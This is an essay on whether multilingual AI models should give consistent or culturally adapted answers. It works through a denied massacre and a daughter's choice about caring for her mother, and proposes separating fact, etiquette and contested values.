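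The case for consistency is strong when officials deny an atrocity. The evidence is the same in every language, and a bilingual user shouldn't get two histories. Fitting the answer to local opinion would be a serious mistake, since censorship may be the only reason people believe the denial. The survivors probably speak the same language as the officials denying it. Adaptation can still help with presentation, because a local reader may need less background, know the event by another name, or have lost relatives in it.

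Presenting several views works if the model explains how strong the evidence is for each. When a government denies killings that the evidence shows took place, the model should state that they happened, report the denial as the government's position, and identify the sources. Giving the two accounts equal weight would mislead the user. But if historians disagree about the number of deaths, the model should give the same competing estimates in every language.

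### Caring for elderly parents

Suppose a woman writes that her mother can no longer live alone, and asks whether to take her in or find a care home. Good advice depends on where she lives. Care homes may be excellent in one city and unavailable in another, and some countries, including China and Singapore, legally require adult children to support their parents. A model that always recommended putting her career first would also treat one culture's priorities as common sense.

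Adapting advice to local norms could help a Chinese-speaking woman who is deciding how to care for her mother anticipate what her relatives expect. But advice based on the assumption that a Chinese speaker should care for her mother at home may push her towards giving up a job she needs. MIT Sloan reports that English prompts telling GPT and ERNIE to answer as a Chinese person moved their answers towards Chinese cultural patterns. Such prompts could help her predict what an aunt might say, but the answers wouldn't show what she should do.

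The daughter probably needs to know the costs and the law, and to think through what she, her mother and her siblings want. The model could briefly mention Confucian, religious and liberal views on family duty, then help her apply the ones she finds convincing. A survey of these views would be more useful to a student writing an essay.

### Separating fact, etiquette and contested value

Both cases are easier to resolve if the model treats different parts of the answer differently.

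| Part of the answer | Massacre | Elderly mother | What the answer should depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Whether soldiers killed the villagers | What care costs and what the law requires | The evidence, and the place in question |
| Etiquette | How to speak about the dead | How to raise the subject with an older brother | The customs of the people involved |
| Contested value | Whether to prosecute or pardon the soldiers | How much of her career the daughter should give up | The user's own values, with other serious views explained |

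A model that always favoured consistency would keep the facts about the massacre the same, but it could write a blunt message that offends the older brother. A model that always favoured adaptation could write a suitable message but misstate the facts about the massacre. Presenting several views is most useful for the questions about values and could do harm if a model did it for every fact. OpenAI's localisation policy similarly distinguishes tone from facts.

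Developers can also test facts, wording and advice on values separately, since a single score for consistency or cultural fit would mix all three. They can compare factual claims across languages, ask local readers whether the wording is appropriate, and check whether advice on values changes when the user states different priorities.

The distinction doesn't settle how to classify each question. The government in the first case would call its denial a fact. Whether the killings were genocide depends on both evidence and a legal definition. People who believe in universal rights would object to treating a woman's right to work as a contested value, even in a country where most people treat it as one. In the PLURAL experiment, the trained models' answers on gender equality barely changed, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety norms may have limited the effect of the training.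 They leave open whether matching local opinion on gender equality more closely would be faithful representation or harmful bias.

It is also unclear who speaks for a culture. Surveys count every respondent's answers, but averaging them hides disagreement within a country. The managers who provided PLURAL's test scores aren't typical citizens, and its human evaluators were disproportionately young and male. Governments may define the target, but they have their own interests. Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, for instance, has assessed 163 models, and Taiwan News reports that one of its three criteria is alignment with Taiwan's values. Taiwanese people disagree about many of those values, including how to deal with China.

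A model adapted to the majority's values can end up telling dissenters what everyone around them already says. A daughter, for example, may be asking a chatbot about a care home because nobody in her family will discuss it. A developer could let users state their own values and give these priority over the national average, but many users won't know that this option exists or that the model has made assumptions about them.

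Guessing works even less well for people who live outside the country where their language is mainly spoken. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that one language can express many cultures and one culture can use several languages. A woman writing in Chinese from Toronto may need an answer that takes account of Canadian law, her mother's idea of good manners and her own view of family duty. The model could ask her about all three. But a user who asks about the massacre from inside the country may have good reasons not to reveal where they live or what they believe.
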